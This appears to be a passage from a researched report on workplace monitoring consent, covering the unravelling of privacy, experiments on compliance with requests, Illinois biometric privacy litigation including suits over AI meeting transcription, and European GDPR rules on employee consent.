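Using a PIN may stop being a free choice once some workers choose the scanner. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) explains why with the example of a crate of oranges. A buyer knows that the crate holds at most 100 oranges but can't open it before paying. The seller doesn't have to reveal the number, but the law punishes lying. A seller with 100 oranges will reveal the number, because a silent seller gets a lower price. The buyer then assumes that any silent seller has 99 or fewer, so a seller with 99 reveals the number too. The same reasoning applies all the way down to a seller with one orange, so silence no longer hides anything, a process economists call unravelling.

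Workers can be in the same position as the sellers. In one of Peppet's examples, an employee agrees to wear a badge that tracks his movements, hoping that his hours at his desk will make him look diligent. His colleagues then have to wear one too or let the boss wonder what they are hiding. Peppet quotes a biometrics executive on the effect of mass enrolment in iris scanning: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

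At the invented warehouse, 30 packers enrol freely. The supervisor starts to suspect that the other 70 are clocking in for absent friends, and gives them less overtime. If this costs each of them $500, another 40 enrol, and the remaining 30 look more suspicious. The company never required anyone to enrol, and the first 30 did nothing wrong, but their consent made refusal more expensive for everyone else. Peppet describes a student who felt invaded when another woman told interviewers she didn't want children in the next five years, because silence would now count against every other female candidate.

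Unravelling happens only if the signal is credible and easy to send, and the employer draws the worst conclusion from silence. An employer can infer little about diligence from a preference for a PIN if half the staff have religious or medical reasons for it, or just find it quicker. Social norms can also protect people who stay silent. Peppet cites a study of roughly 3,000 applicants to colleges that made SAT scores optional. Black and female applicants more often withheld reasonable scores, and the researchers thought this might be because many in those groups regarded the test as biased. But Peppet expects norms to give way when the information is worth money, as evidence of hard work usually is.

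Peppet also doubts that forbidding employers to ask helps much, since keen workers will volunteer the information. A rule against using the information goes further. The PIN remains a real alternative only if supervisors don't know who uses it or can't act on that knowledge. But such a rule also stops a diligent worker from proving her diligence, and Peppet acknowledges the objection that people with something to hide have no right to shelter among the others. Her wish to be judged on evidence is reasonable, but acting on it affects other workers too.

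### Void, unfair or conditional?

Three conclusions about the packer's signature remain open, and they have different consequences for monitoring.

If the employer's power makes all such consent void, then no signed release justifies any monitoring. A fingerprint clock or driver camera would need some other justification, such as safety or a legal duty, and employers would have to stop using tools that had none. This would protect workers well, but employers have the same power when a worker agrees to her hours and wages, and few people think that every employment contract is void. Nor could the packer who asked to enrol give permission, even for something she wanted. One could limit the rule to intrusive monitoring, but then the main reason for rejecting consent would be the intrusion, not the employer's power.

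Alternatively, the consent may be valid even though the employer exploits the worker. Exploitation usually means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and it can happen in a deal that she accepts and benefits from. Scott Anderson says most current debate about capitalist employment concerns exploitation rather than coercion. On this view, an applicant who signs because she needs the work does permit the scan, so the company doesn't wrong her by taking her fingerprint, but the bargain is still unfair. The remedies, which resemble a minimum wage, are limits on what employers may collect or compensation for those they monitor. Klein would call such limits coercive, but a rule that binds every employer also stops them from competing by demanding ever more data. This account fits the applicant who knew the terms, but it understates the wrong done by the supervisor with the noon deadline,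 who threatened someone who already had a job.

The remaining view is that consent is valid only if refusing has no serious consequences. This is false as a general principle, since a patient can validly consent to surgery even if she would die without it. The view is more plausible when limited to consequences that the person asking for consent controls, and an employer controls most of the consequences of refusing a scan. The limited version explains why the free PIN matters so much and why suspicion can undo its effect. It also puts the burden of proof on an employer that relies on consent, which would have to show that people who refused kept their pay, shifts and prospects. Signed forms would not be enough. The boundary is vague, although a slower queue at the gate is surely acceptable and a month of night shifts is not. Applicants are also a hard case, because one who is turned away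 for refusing loses only a job she never had. But an applicant's signature is still poor evidence that she is willing to be scanned, because she too may be choosing between the scanner and eight weeks without pay.

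## How do people respond when someone with power asks?

People often agree to intrusive requests even when refusing carries no penalty. A packer who is allowed to use a PIN instead of a fingerprint scanner still has to ask for the PIN, which may be hard if her supervisor is holding out the consent form. The clearest evidence of this comes from experiments unrelated to work.

### Handing over a phone

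Sommers and Bohns, in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), asked 103 students at an American university to unlock their phones and hand them over. The experimenter, an undergraduate in ordinary clothes, wanted to take each phone out of the room "to check for some things". All but three students complied, more than half without hesitating, and only two voiced any unease. Another 100 students in the same laboratory were asked to imagine the request. Of these, 28% said they would comply, and 14% thought a reasonable person would.

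In a second experiment, with 200 students, the experimenter tested an obvious remedy by telling half of them that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment.

| | Handed over the phone | Predicted they would | Predicted a reasonable person would |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 100 of 103 (97%) | 28% | 14% |
| Second, no mention of refusing | 47 of 52 (90%) | 12% | 27% |
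| Second, told they could refuse | 44 of 53 (83%) | 30% | 39% |

Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons, not because they lack information, so telling them their rights may have little effect. Compliance fell from 90% without the warning to 83% with it, a drop that could easily be chance. But with only about 50 students in each group, the true effect could be anything from a slight rise in compliance to a fall of around 20 percentage points, so the warning may help some people. Fear of a penalty explains little of the compliance among warned students, because 81% of those who heard or read the warning understood that they could refuse and keep their payment.

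Embarrassment is a more likely explanation. Refusing a direct request implies that the person asking is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper, and many people would rather give in than imply that. The students may also have deferred to the experimenter's authority, or responded out of habit to a polite request that came with a reason, even an empty one. Bohns's earlier studies support the embarrassment explanation. In them, people approached more than 14,000 strangers with various requests, and the strangers found it harder to refuse than the askers expected, although the askers had little authority. Fewer people complied when the request came by flyer or email.

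Someone who only imagines a request doesn't feel this embarrassment. Students in the first experiment rated how free they felt to refuse on a seven-point scale. Those who faced the request averaged 3.3, while those who imagined it averaged 4.1. Sommers and Bohns argue that judges deciding whether a suspect agreed freely to a search also overestimate how free the suspect felt to refuse. A personnel manager reviewing signed releases could make the same mistake. In later experiments, reported in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024), Sommers and Bohns found the same gap with searches of bags, with a more representative sample, and when people could earn money by predicting correctly.

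High compliance doesn't prove unwillingness, since some students may not have minded. Under Appelbaum and colleagues' model, embarrassment at a polite request would not make the students' consent involuntary, because the experimenter did nothing illegitimate. But the results complicate the case for the free PIN, because a worker who would lose nothing by refusing may still sign to avoid awkwardness.

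### How far a manager resembles an experimenter

Workers might comply more or less often than the students did. A manager has more power than a student experimenter, and the worker has to keep working with him, which would suggest higher compliance. But the students gave up their phones only briefly, and they may have trusted the university not to let anything terrible happen to them. A worker who faces years of monitoring has more reason to refuse. Refusing could also be easier if the request comes on paper or on a screen, although Sommers and Bohns expect a written form to help little if the person asking hovers while the worker fills it in.

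Records of police searches suggest that higher stakes don't necessarily make people refuse. In one six-month period in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search, and all but three agreed. Sommers and Bohns asked 99 people online to guess what share had agreed, with a bonus for accuracy, and the average guess was 65%. The comparison with work is imperfect, because a police officer isn't a manager and a driver may think that refusing looks like guilt. But a packer may have a similar worry if the supervisor already suspects people who prefer the PIN.

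In four later studies of consent in organisations, summarised in the journal newsletter OBHDP (2025), Bohns and Rachel Schlund found that people who ask for consent overestimate how informed the other person feels. The newsletter gives the example of Verizon New England, which in the early 2000s required employees to use company phones with GPS tracking. The employees formally agreed, but later questioned whether they had understood that the company could also track them off its property. In HRM Asia's *Employee consent goes beyond legal compliance*, Bohns explains that people who know the material well assume their explanation is clear, while employees need time to take it in. A manager who sincerely believes he has explained a tool may therefore be wrong.

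### What workers say they would need

The most detailed study of consent to workplace sensing is *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023). In August 2022, the researchers recruited 15 people from ten organisations and held six discussions of about 90 minutes, one of which became an interview with one participant. Participants imagined that their employer had introduced Amellio, a fictional app that collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor and tells workers about their own wellbeing. Amellio is optional, but managers encourage workers to use it.

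The researchers asked participants to judge this arrangement by a standard of affirmative consent, which requires a real "yes" rather than just the absence of a "no". Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, developed the standard for sexual consent, which should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific (FRIES). Participants also commented on three proposed improvements: a redesigned consent screen, a meeting with the manager and an Amellio developer, and a government policy on employee health data. Chowdhary and colleagues sorted the obstacles into four layers.

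| Layer | Obstacles | Changes participants wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's built-in power | Control over pay and, in the US, health insurance; weak privacy rights; profit comes before workers' interests | Outside oversight, stronger law, benefits that match the cost of sharing data |
| Consequences of that power | Workers don't know their rights, can't negotiate, feel pressed to agree and can't hold the employer to account | Opt-in with no penalty for refusing, time to think, group meetings, ways to get redress |
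| Risks of the technology | Sensitive data; doubtful or biased inferences | Evidence that it works, limits on storage, clarity about who sees the data |
| Barriers in the design | All-or-nothing terms; no easy way to revisit a decision | Separate consent for each function, regular reminders, a clear way to say no |

Participants were wary even of the meeting, which the researchers had designed to help them. One with experience as a union organiser thought that attending would reveal that a worker had concerns. Another had worries about Amellio that he couldn't raise without revealing to his manager that he was autistic. He also didn't want managers to know who had signed up, because this could change what everyone regards as normal. He suggested that if the employer really cared about health, it could give each worker $500 to spend on a gym or a gadget without asking what they bought.

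They disagreed about how strict the standard should be. Some thought enthusiasm unnecessary, because people often trade data for a useful service without it. One saw no coercion as long as the employer asked everyone and didn't single people out. Others doubted that companies would obey new rules, or feared that tired workers would just click through the extra consent requests.

A study of fifteen people can identify obstacles but can't show how common they are. The participants were highly educated, all were white or Asian, and most worked in technology. They probably noticed more technical problems than a typical packer would, and some may have had less to fear from refusing. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) covers a wider range of jobs. It draws on Reddit posts and ten interviews with workers and managers in fields such as hospitality, logistics and construction. It documents workers'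 tactics for resisting surveillance, so a worker who stays in a monitored job may still object to the monitoring. However, people who post about surveillance are probably those who mind it most.

### What makes monitoring more acceptable

A larger study also suggests that employees want to keep data away from managers. Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025), in *Who's watching you?*, presented 886 employees with scenarios about software that monitors their work. According to *Article published* (2025), a summary by their university, FAU, employees felt that the software invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about evaluation and were less accepting of the software when managers could see the data. Managers' access can also affect what the data is used for, because a manager who sees it can use it to score people. But the employees were responding to scenarios, and the phone experiments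 show that people can be bad at predicting their own behaviour.

Online gig workers have something closer to a real choice about monitoring. *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* (2023) reports experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do short paid tasks. On average, workers needed an extra $1.80 an hour on Mechanical Turk and $1.60 on Prolific to accept monitoring, or roughly 38% and 29% of their hourly earnings. These workers earned only about $5 an hour and could usually look for another task, so the amounts don't transfer to a warehouse. Still, when people can easily refuse monitoring, many want substantial compensation to accept it.

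The same experiments cast doubt on some of the remedies the Amellio participants proposed. Telling workers about the monitoring policy made them more willing to accept monitoring only when it was light. Letting them remove sensitive information did not significantly reduce their privacy concerns about intensive monitoring. *Good Intentions, Bad Inventions* (Constantinides and Quercia, 2022) cites earlier research in which employees were willing to accept monitoring only if the company openly explained its motives. Both findings can be true if openness is necessary for acceptance but not enough when a tool collects a great deal.

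Some workers welcome monitoring because they get something from it. Women in the gig experiments were more willing than men to accept monitored jobs, partly because they thought monitoring would help protect their pay. However, in *Gender Wage Gap in Online Gig Economy*, Liang, Hong and colleagues studied real bids after a platform introduced monitoring and found that women were less willing than men to bid for monitored jobs. These conflicting findings are a reason not to assume that any group of workers is content to be watched.

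Some office workers are also more willing to share data if they get something in return, but employers can't assume that all of them are. In *Occupant Privacy Perception, Awareness, and Preferences in Smart Office Environments* (2022), a study based on about two dozen interviews, 33% of participants said that insights into their wellbeing would make them more willing to share data, including video. Another 63% said that such insights would make little or no difference, or that their willingness would depend on how useful the insights were.

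Workers can make these choices only if they know about the monitoring. Constantinides and Quercia cite a finding that one in two British employees thinks their employer is probably monitoring them, which measures suspicion more than knowledge. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a report by Californian research and labour organisations on dozens of monitoring platforms, which employers often use without workers' knowledge or consent. Even a worker who knows about a program may not know where her data goes, and so cannot consider that when deciding whether to consent. ABC News reports that researchers at three American universities found common monitoring programs passing names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

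### Refusal with a job at stake

None of these experiments put a participant's regular job at risk. *WELD* (2025) comes closer to the real situation. It describes a dataset of employees' emotions, collected from November 2021 to May 2024 through a Chinese technology company's wellbeing monitoring programme. Employees signed a consent form each year and could withdraw their consent, and signing was never a condition of employment. The researchers left out data from each new hire's first four weeks, when people have most reason to worry about keeping the job. They state that employees who declined suffered no documented or perceived adverse consequences.

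These are good protections, and they show that an employer can make such a form optional. But the form covered participation in the study, and the monitoring programme had begun earlier, so employees who declined may still have been monitored. To judge whether employees felt free to decline, we would also need to know how many did and what later happened to their pay and promotions.

Domestic workers in smart homes, where employers have cameras and other connected devices, are at the other extreme. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) compares findings from 2022 and 2025 on workers under *kafala*, a sponsorship system that ties a migrant's right to stay in the country to her employer. Workers voiced less open discomfort in 2025 than in 2022, but this doesn't necessarily show growing acceptance, because they had made a habit of adjusting their behaviour in case someone was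 watching. The paper argues that such adjustment often reflects limited options, since speaking up carries social and financial risks.

A low refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the consequences of refusing and how the employer asked. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of feeling awkward about saying no, and surveys can record what people think they would accept, but neither can measure how many workers would refuse their own manager. An employer with a genuinely optional scanner could find out by having half of its new staff choose in private and the other half in front of a supervisor. If many more people chose the PIN in private, some of those who enrolled in front of the supervisor would probably have chosen it too if they had been alone.

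## What has litigation under Illinois's biometric privacy law shown?

Illinois has probably had more lawsuits over workers' biometric data than anywhere else, and nearly all the leading cases involve companies that took fingerprints without first getting a signed consent form. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue over this even if nobody has stolen or misused their data. A company that gets a correct form signed has usually satisfied the consent rule, however hard it was for the worker to refuse. The cases therefore show a good deal about whether employers inform workers but very little about whether workers agree freely.

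### What the Act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) applies to fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of the hand or face. It also applies to information based on them that a company uses to identify someone, such as a fingerprint template. A private employer that installs a fingerprint clock has to:

1. publish a written policy for destroying the data once its purpose is served, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company if that comes sooner
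2. tell each worker in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, for what specific purpose and for how long
3. get a written release from the worker before the first scan
4. get the worker's consent before disclosing the data to anyone else, such as a payroll company, unless an exception such as a court warrant applies
5. protect the data with reasonable care, and at least as well as it protects other confidential information.

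The Act also forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from biometric data, even with consent. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. A court may award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are greater, plus legal fees. It can also order the company to change its practices.

The Act's consent rule requires a "written release", which it defines as informed written consent or, since 2024, an electronic signature. For employers, it also accepts "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". A separate provision still requires the employer to give the worker written notice, but nothing in the Act requires that she be able to refuse.

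Illinois legislators let employers make a job depend on consent to biometric data collection. The Belmont Report would class that pressure as coercion if a researcher applied it. Colorado, by contrast, limits when employers may set this condition.

The legislators seem to have been thinking mainly about shoppers. In their findings, they mention finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, and worry that people whose data leaked would stop using such services. A shopper who dislikes the scanner can pay cash, so her signature is decent evidence that she is willing. The *Employer's Guide to the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act*, by the law firm Hinshaw, notes that legislators did not specifically anticipate hourly workers clocking in with finger scans. But they can't have overlooked employment altogether, since they wrote a special rule that makes it easier for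 employers to get consent.

### How a missing form became so expensive

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people can sue a company for collecting their biometric data without a signed release, even if no further harm followed. For about a decade, companies had been able to hope that they would not be liable in such cases. A theme park had scanned a 14-year-old boy's thumb for a season pass without a signed release from him or his mother. The court held that he was "aggrieved" because the park had violated his rights under the Act, so his mother did not have to show that he had lost money or that anyone had misused the scan. It reasoned that making people wait for a leak before suing would defeat the Act's purpose of preventing leaks.

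In *McDonald v. Symphony Bronzeville Park* (2022), the court rejected another defence, based on workers' compensation. Under that system, employees are paid for injuries at work without having to prove fault and, in return, generally can't sue their employer over them. A nursing home argued that this rule barred a claim over its fingerprint clock. The court disagreed because losing control of one's biometric data is not the kind of injury the system is meant to cover. Had the nursing home won, most claims by employees against their own employers would have failed, and the Act would have protected customers better than employees.

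The first jury trial under the Act, *Rogers v. BNSF Railway*, followed in October 2022. Truck drivers had registered their fingerprints to pass through the gates of BNSF's Illinois rail yards. The railway blamed the contractor that ran the gates, but the jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, roughly one for each driver. At $5,000 each, the judgment came to $228 million. The judge later left the finding of liability in place but threw out the award and ordered a new trial on damages. BNSF then settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver before legal fees.

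The Illinois Supreme Court issued two further decisions in February 2023. *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* gave people five years to sue, rather than the one year the employer had argued for. *Cothron v. White Castle* held, by four votes to three, that a new claim arises with every scan. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the burger chain, scanned her finger to see her pay slips and use a work computer. She alleged that White Castle did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the Act took effect.

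The dissenters in *Cothron* thought that a person loses control of her fingerprint only once, when a company first scans it without permission, because the company already has it when she comes back the next day. The majority relied on the wording of the Act, under which a time clock "collects" a fingerprint each time it reads one to compare it with the stored template. The dissenters explained the harm to privacy better, but the majority's reading fits the idea of consent as permission for an act, which a company needs every time it acts.

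White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 current and former employees, or around $1.8 million each. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), the majority acknowledged the risk of "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature. The majority also observed that a winning party "may" recover damages under the Act, so judges can award less than the full amount.

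### One recovery per person

In August 2024, the legislature amended the law so that a company that repeatedly takes the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits one violation, for which that person can recover at most once. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment did not make clear whether it applied to lawsuits already filed, and several trial judges held that it did not apply to them.

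On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed three of those rulings in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railway made him scan his fingerprints when he entered and left its sites, about 1,500 times in all. According to *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026), another plaintiff, John Gregg, alleged at least 700 violations by his employer. The table shows the most that each plaintiff could claim for unlawful collection, along with two invented examples in which people scan in and out on 250 working days a year.

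| Claim | One award per scan | One award per person |
|---|---|---|
| Clay, 1,500 scans, reckless or intentional | $7.5 million | $5,000 |
| Clay, 1,500 scans, negligent | $1.5 million | $1,000 |
| Gregg, 700 scans, reckless or intentional | $3.5 million | $5,000 |
| One worker for a year, negligent | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| 800 workers for a year, negligent | $400 million | $800,000 |

The ruling depended on a distinction in Illinois law between substance and procedure. A new rule about what people must do normally applies only to the future, while a change to the available remedy counts as procedural and applies to pending cases. The plaintiffs argued that reducing thousands of violations to one was plainly a change of substance. HCAMag's *Seventh Circuit limits BIPA damages to one recovery per employee* (2026) reports that the court disagreed, because the legislature had amended the section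 on damages and left the consent requirements untouched. The court also reasoned that *Cothron* had decided when a claim arises, not how many awards a person must receive, and that the amendment took away nothing the plaintiffs owned, because nobody in Illinois has a vested right to a particular remedy.

A company might still owe more than $5,000 per worker. Duffy and colleagues point out that the amendment covers only unlawful collection and unlawful disclosure. A company that took a fingerprint without a release and then passed it to a payroll firm might therefore owe two awards, and perhaps another for having no deletion policy. The amendment wouldn't have reduced the BNSF verdict, since the jury had counted only one violation per driver. Even one award per worker can be a large total when the workforce is large. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Grant Upheld by Appeals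 Court* (2025) reports a case in which more than 800 workers at a railway services company had used the clocks. One award each would total between $800,000 and $4 million.

*Clay* may not settle the question, because a federal court can only predict how the Illinois Supreme Court would read Illinois law. Some observers had expected the judges to refer the question to that court, but the panel thought the state court's past rulings were consistent enough to decide it, according to Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026). State appeal courts don't have to follow *Clay*, and they had not yet addressed the question when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared. The ruling could also send more cases to state courts, because a single worker's claim against an out-of-state company generally needs to be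 worth more than $75,000 to qualify for federal court, and one worth $5,000 may have to be heard by a state judge.

### When workers did sign

None of the leading decisions depended on whether a worker had signed freely. The plaintiffs in *Rosenbach*, *McDonald*, *Tims*, *Cothron*, *Rogers* and *Clay* all complained, in some form, that the company had scanned them without first getting a proper release. In the few recent cases where some workers did sign, the reported arguments have been about what the form covered or who had signed it.

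Tiara Thomas, who worked for the disability services provider Cornerstone from 2020 to 2022, alleges that employees signed a form about its fingerprint clock that did not mention sending their data to the payroll company ADP. Cornerstone, which gets most of its revenue from the state, relied on an exemption for government contractors. HCAMag's *Illinois court limits BIPA exemption for government contractors using fingerprint clocks* reports that on 28 April 2026 an Illinois appeal court held that the exemption protects a contractor only for conduct within its government work, and sent the case back for trial. Thomas has not yet proved her allegations, but if she does, the defect will be one that a form that disclosed more would have cured.

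The court also answered Cornerstone's objection that it would have to run different systems for different staff, noting that contractors have other ways to comply, such as getting employees' consent. In practice this means getting a signature, which is easy for an employer that is allowed to refuse to employ anyone who won't sign.

The Seventh Circuit read the exemption the same way on 30 September 2026, in another case against Union Pacific. Bilyk (2026), in *Truck drivers' class action against Union Pacific proceeds*, reports that the railway had cited its contracts with Metra, Chicago's commuter rail agency, and other public bodies. The judges ruled that such contracts do not protect a company when the alleged violations are unrelated to them. The driver Ernest Payton can therefore pursue a claim that may cover thousands of others.

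In June 2026 a federal judge let a former employee of Universal Intermodal, one of the companies in *Clay*, sue it on behalf of a class of workers. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that the judge did so even though some members of the class might have signed consent forms. The forms may still defeat those members' claims later, but a company can't block the whole case just by showing that some people signed.

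Courts rarely ask whether workers were pressured to consent, partly because of class actions. To sue as a group, workers need a question that has the same answer for all of them, such as whether the company had a release form. Whether workers felt free to refuse could require hundreds of separate answers, because some may have wanted the scanner while others feared a supervisor or never read the form. Class actions aren't the full explanation, since a written policy of dismissing everyone who refuses would apply to the whole class. But the law's definition of a release would probably defeat a claim based on that policy.

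A worker would also find it hard to argue that she signed under duress. General contract law lets people escape agreements made under an improper threat, but American courts seldom treat a threat to fire someone as improper if the employer was free to fire her anyway. The Illinois legislature has also specifically allowed employers to make signing a condition of employment, so the supervisor with the noon deadline would have a strong defence.

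Clay drove onto Union Pacific's sites as a visiting truck driver but, on his account, did not work for the railway. The wording about conditions of employment refers to a release by "an employee", so a railway might not be able to rely on it for him and would need his informed written consent or electronic signature. A court could then have to decide whether a driver's consent is "informed", and whether he has consented at all, if refusing means leaving without delivering his load. The railway cases have not reached that question because the drivers say nobody obtained proper releases.

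### Voiceprints and driver cameras

AI tools have brought a new kind of lawsuit, in which the main dispute is whether the software collects biometric data at all. Fingerprint clocks clearly do, but meeting transcription software is a harder case because it has to tell speakers apart and may or may not create voiceprints to do so.

Katelin Cruz sued the company behind Fireflies.ai, an AI meeting assistant, in December 2025. She alleges that she joined a virtual meeting in which the host, an Illinois nonprofit, had switched on the assistant. According to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (2026), she says she had no Fireflies account, never accepted its terms and never gave written consent. Fisher Phillips' *AI Meeting Tools Are the Latest Target of Illinois BIPA Class Actions* adds that the tool allegedly identified speakers by creating and storing voiceprints.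 If her account is right, whoever switched on the assistant may have accepted an agreement but could not sign a release for everyone else in the meeting.

Five Illinois residents made a similar claim against Microsoft in February 2026. They allege that live transcription in Teams, its meeting software, measures the pitch, tone and timbre of each voice to work out who is speaking (Devlin, *Microsoft Facing Class Action Lawsuit Alleging Teams Illegally Collects Voice Data*). This step, called diarisation, can label a passage "Speaker A" without attaching a name. In May Microsoft asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that routine transcription does not produce voiceprints because the data does not personally identify anyone (Law360, *Basich et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2026).

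A ruling against Meta may weaken that defence. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, a proposed class action over alleged voiceprints, a federal court in California refused to end the case before trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes from the ruling that a company is at risk if it processes voice data in ways that could identify people, even if it never uses the data for that purpose. This seems the right test for workers, because an employer with a recording sorted by speaker and the meeting's invitation list can often work out who Speaker A is. Still, the court decided only that the claim could go ahead, and each case will depend on what the software stores.

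Driver cameras raise the same problem with faces. Lytx, which sells video systems for truck cabs, faced a claim under the Act that ended in payments to thousands of drivers. Yahoo Finance's *Driver's biometrics case against ULH expands to class action* (2026) puts the payments at about $650 to $850 each. They don't establish that every camera that tracks eyelids "scans face geometry" in the legal sense. The Act doesn't cover plain photographs, and it may not cover a camera that measures drowsiness but can't recognise the driver.

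The Act applies when an employer collects a bodily identifier, so it misses AI-driven monitoring tools that draw intrusive conclusions without one. An employer needs a written release to use a clock that scans a finger only to check who has arrived, but the Act may not apply at all to software that counts keystrokes, scores the content of an email or checks whether a cashier said "please". An employer could infer far more about a worker from such software than from a fingerprint.

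### What the Act achieved

The threat of large awards gave employers a strong reason to tell workers what data they were collecting. To do that accurately, employers had to find out what their time clocks stored and where the biometric templates went. Duffy and colleagues advise employers to trace which suppliers receive biometric data and to check that it is actually deleted, including from backups. Workers benefit from these steps whether or not they were free to refuse, because a deleted template can't leak and the duty to delete it doesn't depend on consent.

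Suppliers also face claims. WorkEasy, which makes fingerprint clocks, has agreed to pay $1.685 million to settle claims that it obtained and stored workers' data without their consent, though it denies wrongdoing. The settlement covers people who used its cloud-based devices in Illinois between 2016 and 2023. It received preliminary court approval on 1 December 2026, according to *$1.685M WorkEasy Settlement Resolves Litigation Over Alleged Biometric Info. Collection, Storage*.

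It is harder to say how much the Act deterred unlawful collection. *Evaluating Litigation Risk* (2026), by the legal technology company Darrow, describes new lawsuits as falling back towards their pre-*Rosenbach* level. Employers may have fixed their paperwork, or lawyers may have lost interest as the likely awards shrank. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect *Clay* to lower settlements further, so lawsuits could keep falling even if employers' practices do not improve.

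The Act also leaves some workers out because it does not apply to state and local government agencies or to many financial institutions. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the Act's health care exclusion can cover finger scans that nurses use to open a medicine cabinet. Union members often have to bring their claims through their contract's grievance procedure instead of in court.

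Business groups object, with some justification, that the awards bear no relation to harm. BNSF faced a judgment of $228 million although the drivers did not have to show that anyone had misused their fingerprints. Defenders of the law usually reply that a small penalty would not have persuaded a railway to use a consent form, and that nobody can undo the harm once a fingerprint leaks. Those arguments justify substantial fixed awards, but not $1.8 million for each White Castle employee. One award per person seems more proportionate, though $1,000 may be too little for a lawyer to take the case unless many workers sue together.

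If the aim is to protect free choice, a more serious flaw is that damages depend on whether workers signed a release, even if they were pressured into signing. A warehouse that fingerprints 100 willing packers without release forms could owe between $100,000 and $500,000, while one that gets 100 correct forms signed by threatening to fire workers owes nothing for collecting the fingerprints.

The legislature could change that result by deleting the words about conditions of employment, or by requiring employers to offer a badge or code as well. So far it has amended the Act only to limit damages and allow electronic signatures. Duffy and colleagues, who write for employers, suggest considering a non-biometric alternative where practical, or dropping a scanner that isn't worth the compliance burden. The Act has never required employers to give workers a real choice about being scanned, but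 some in Illinois may do so to avoid a lawsuit.

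## Why do European regulators usually reject employee consent?

A signed release that protects an employer in Illinois would often not protect one in Europe. European regulators think workers can rarely refuse their employer freely, so they usually treat a worker's consent as invalid and expect the employer to justify monitoring in some other way. They accept consent only where refusing has no adverse consequences for the worker. The packer who faced the noon deadline would have a strong complaint under this approach, but an employer with a good enough reason could monitor her without asking for her consent.

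### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied across the EU since May 2018, and the UK kept a very similar version after Brexit. The GDPR requires any use of personal data to have at least one of six lawful bases. Two of these, protecting someone's life and performing a public task, seldom matter to a private employer, and the other four give workers very different amounts of control.

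| Lawful basis | Example at work | Can the worker stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Filming staff for a company video | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing |
| Contract | Using bank details to pay wages | Not while the contract requires it |
| Legal obligation | Keeping tax records | Not while the duty lasts |
| Legitimate interests | Logging who enters a server room | She can object, but the employer may override her |

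Under Article 4(11), consent must be freely given, specific to a purpose, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear action. Leaving the default settings on a work phone unchanged doesn't count as consent.

Article 7 also requires an employer that relies on consent to be able to prove that the worker gave it. If a form also covers other matters, the request for consent must stand out and use plain language. A worker may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether she consented freely must pay close attention to whether a contract depended on her agreeing to a use of data that the contract didn't require.

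The GDPR's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, deal with power more directly. According to Recital 43, *Freely given consent*, consent should not justify using data where there is a "clear imbalance" between the parties. The recital mentions public authorities but not employers, because legislators dropped the employment example in the European Commission's 2012 draft. Another recital allows countries to set conditions for employee consent, which would be pointless if such consent were never valid. The GDPR therefore doesn't ban employee consent outright, and regulators' scepticism comes from how they interpret "freely given".

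Article 9 of the GDPR also bans the use of biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, to identify a person unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, though EU or national law can remove it. Another covers duties and rights under employment law. Legitimate interests are not an exception. An employer that uses a fingerprint clock therefore needs both a lawful basis and an exception, while one that counts keystrokes normally needs only a lawful basis.

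### Why regulators doubt that workers can refuse

Regulators explain their reasoning most fully in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017), issued by the Article 29 Working Party, a former committee of national data protection regulators. The Working Party concluded that employees are "almost never" able to give, refuse or revoke consent freely, because they depend on their employer. Consent is invalid if refusing could put the worker at a real or potential disadvantage, and the Working Party thought such a disadvantage highly probable when an employer tracks someone's behaviour over time.

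The packer's consent can fail this test even if nobody threatens her, because the regulators look at what she risks by refusing, whatever her manager intends. Appelbaum and colleagues, by contrast, would call her decision involuntary only if someone had deliberately put illegitimate pressure on her.

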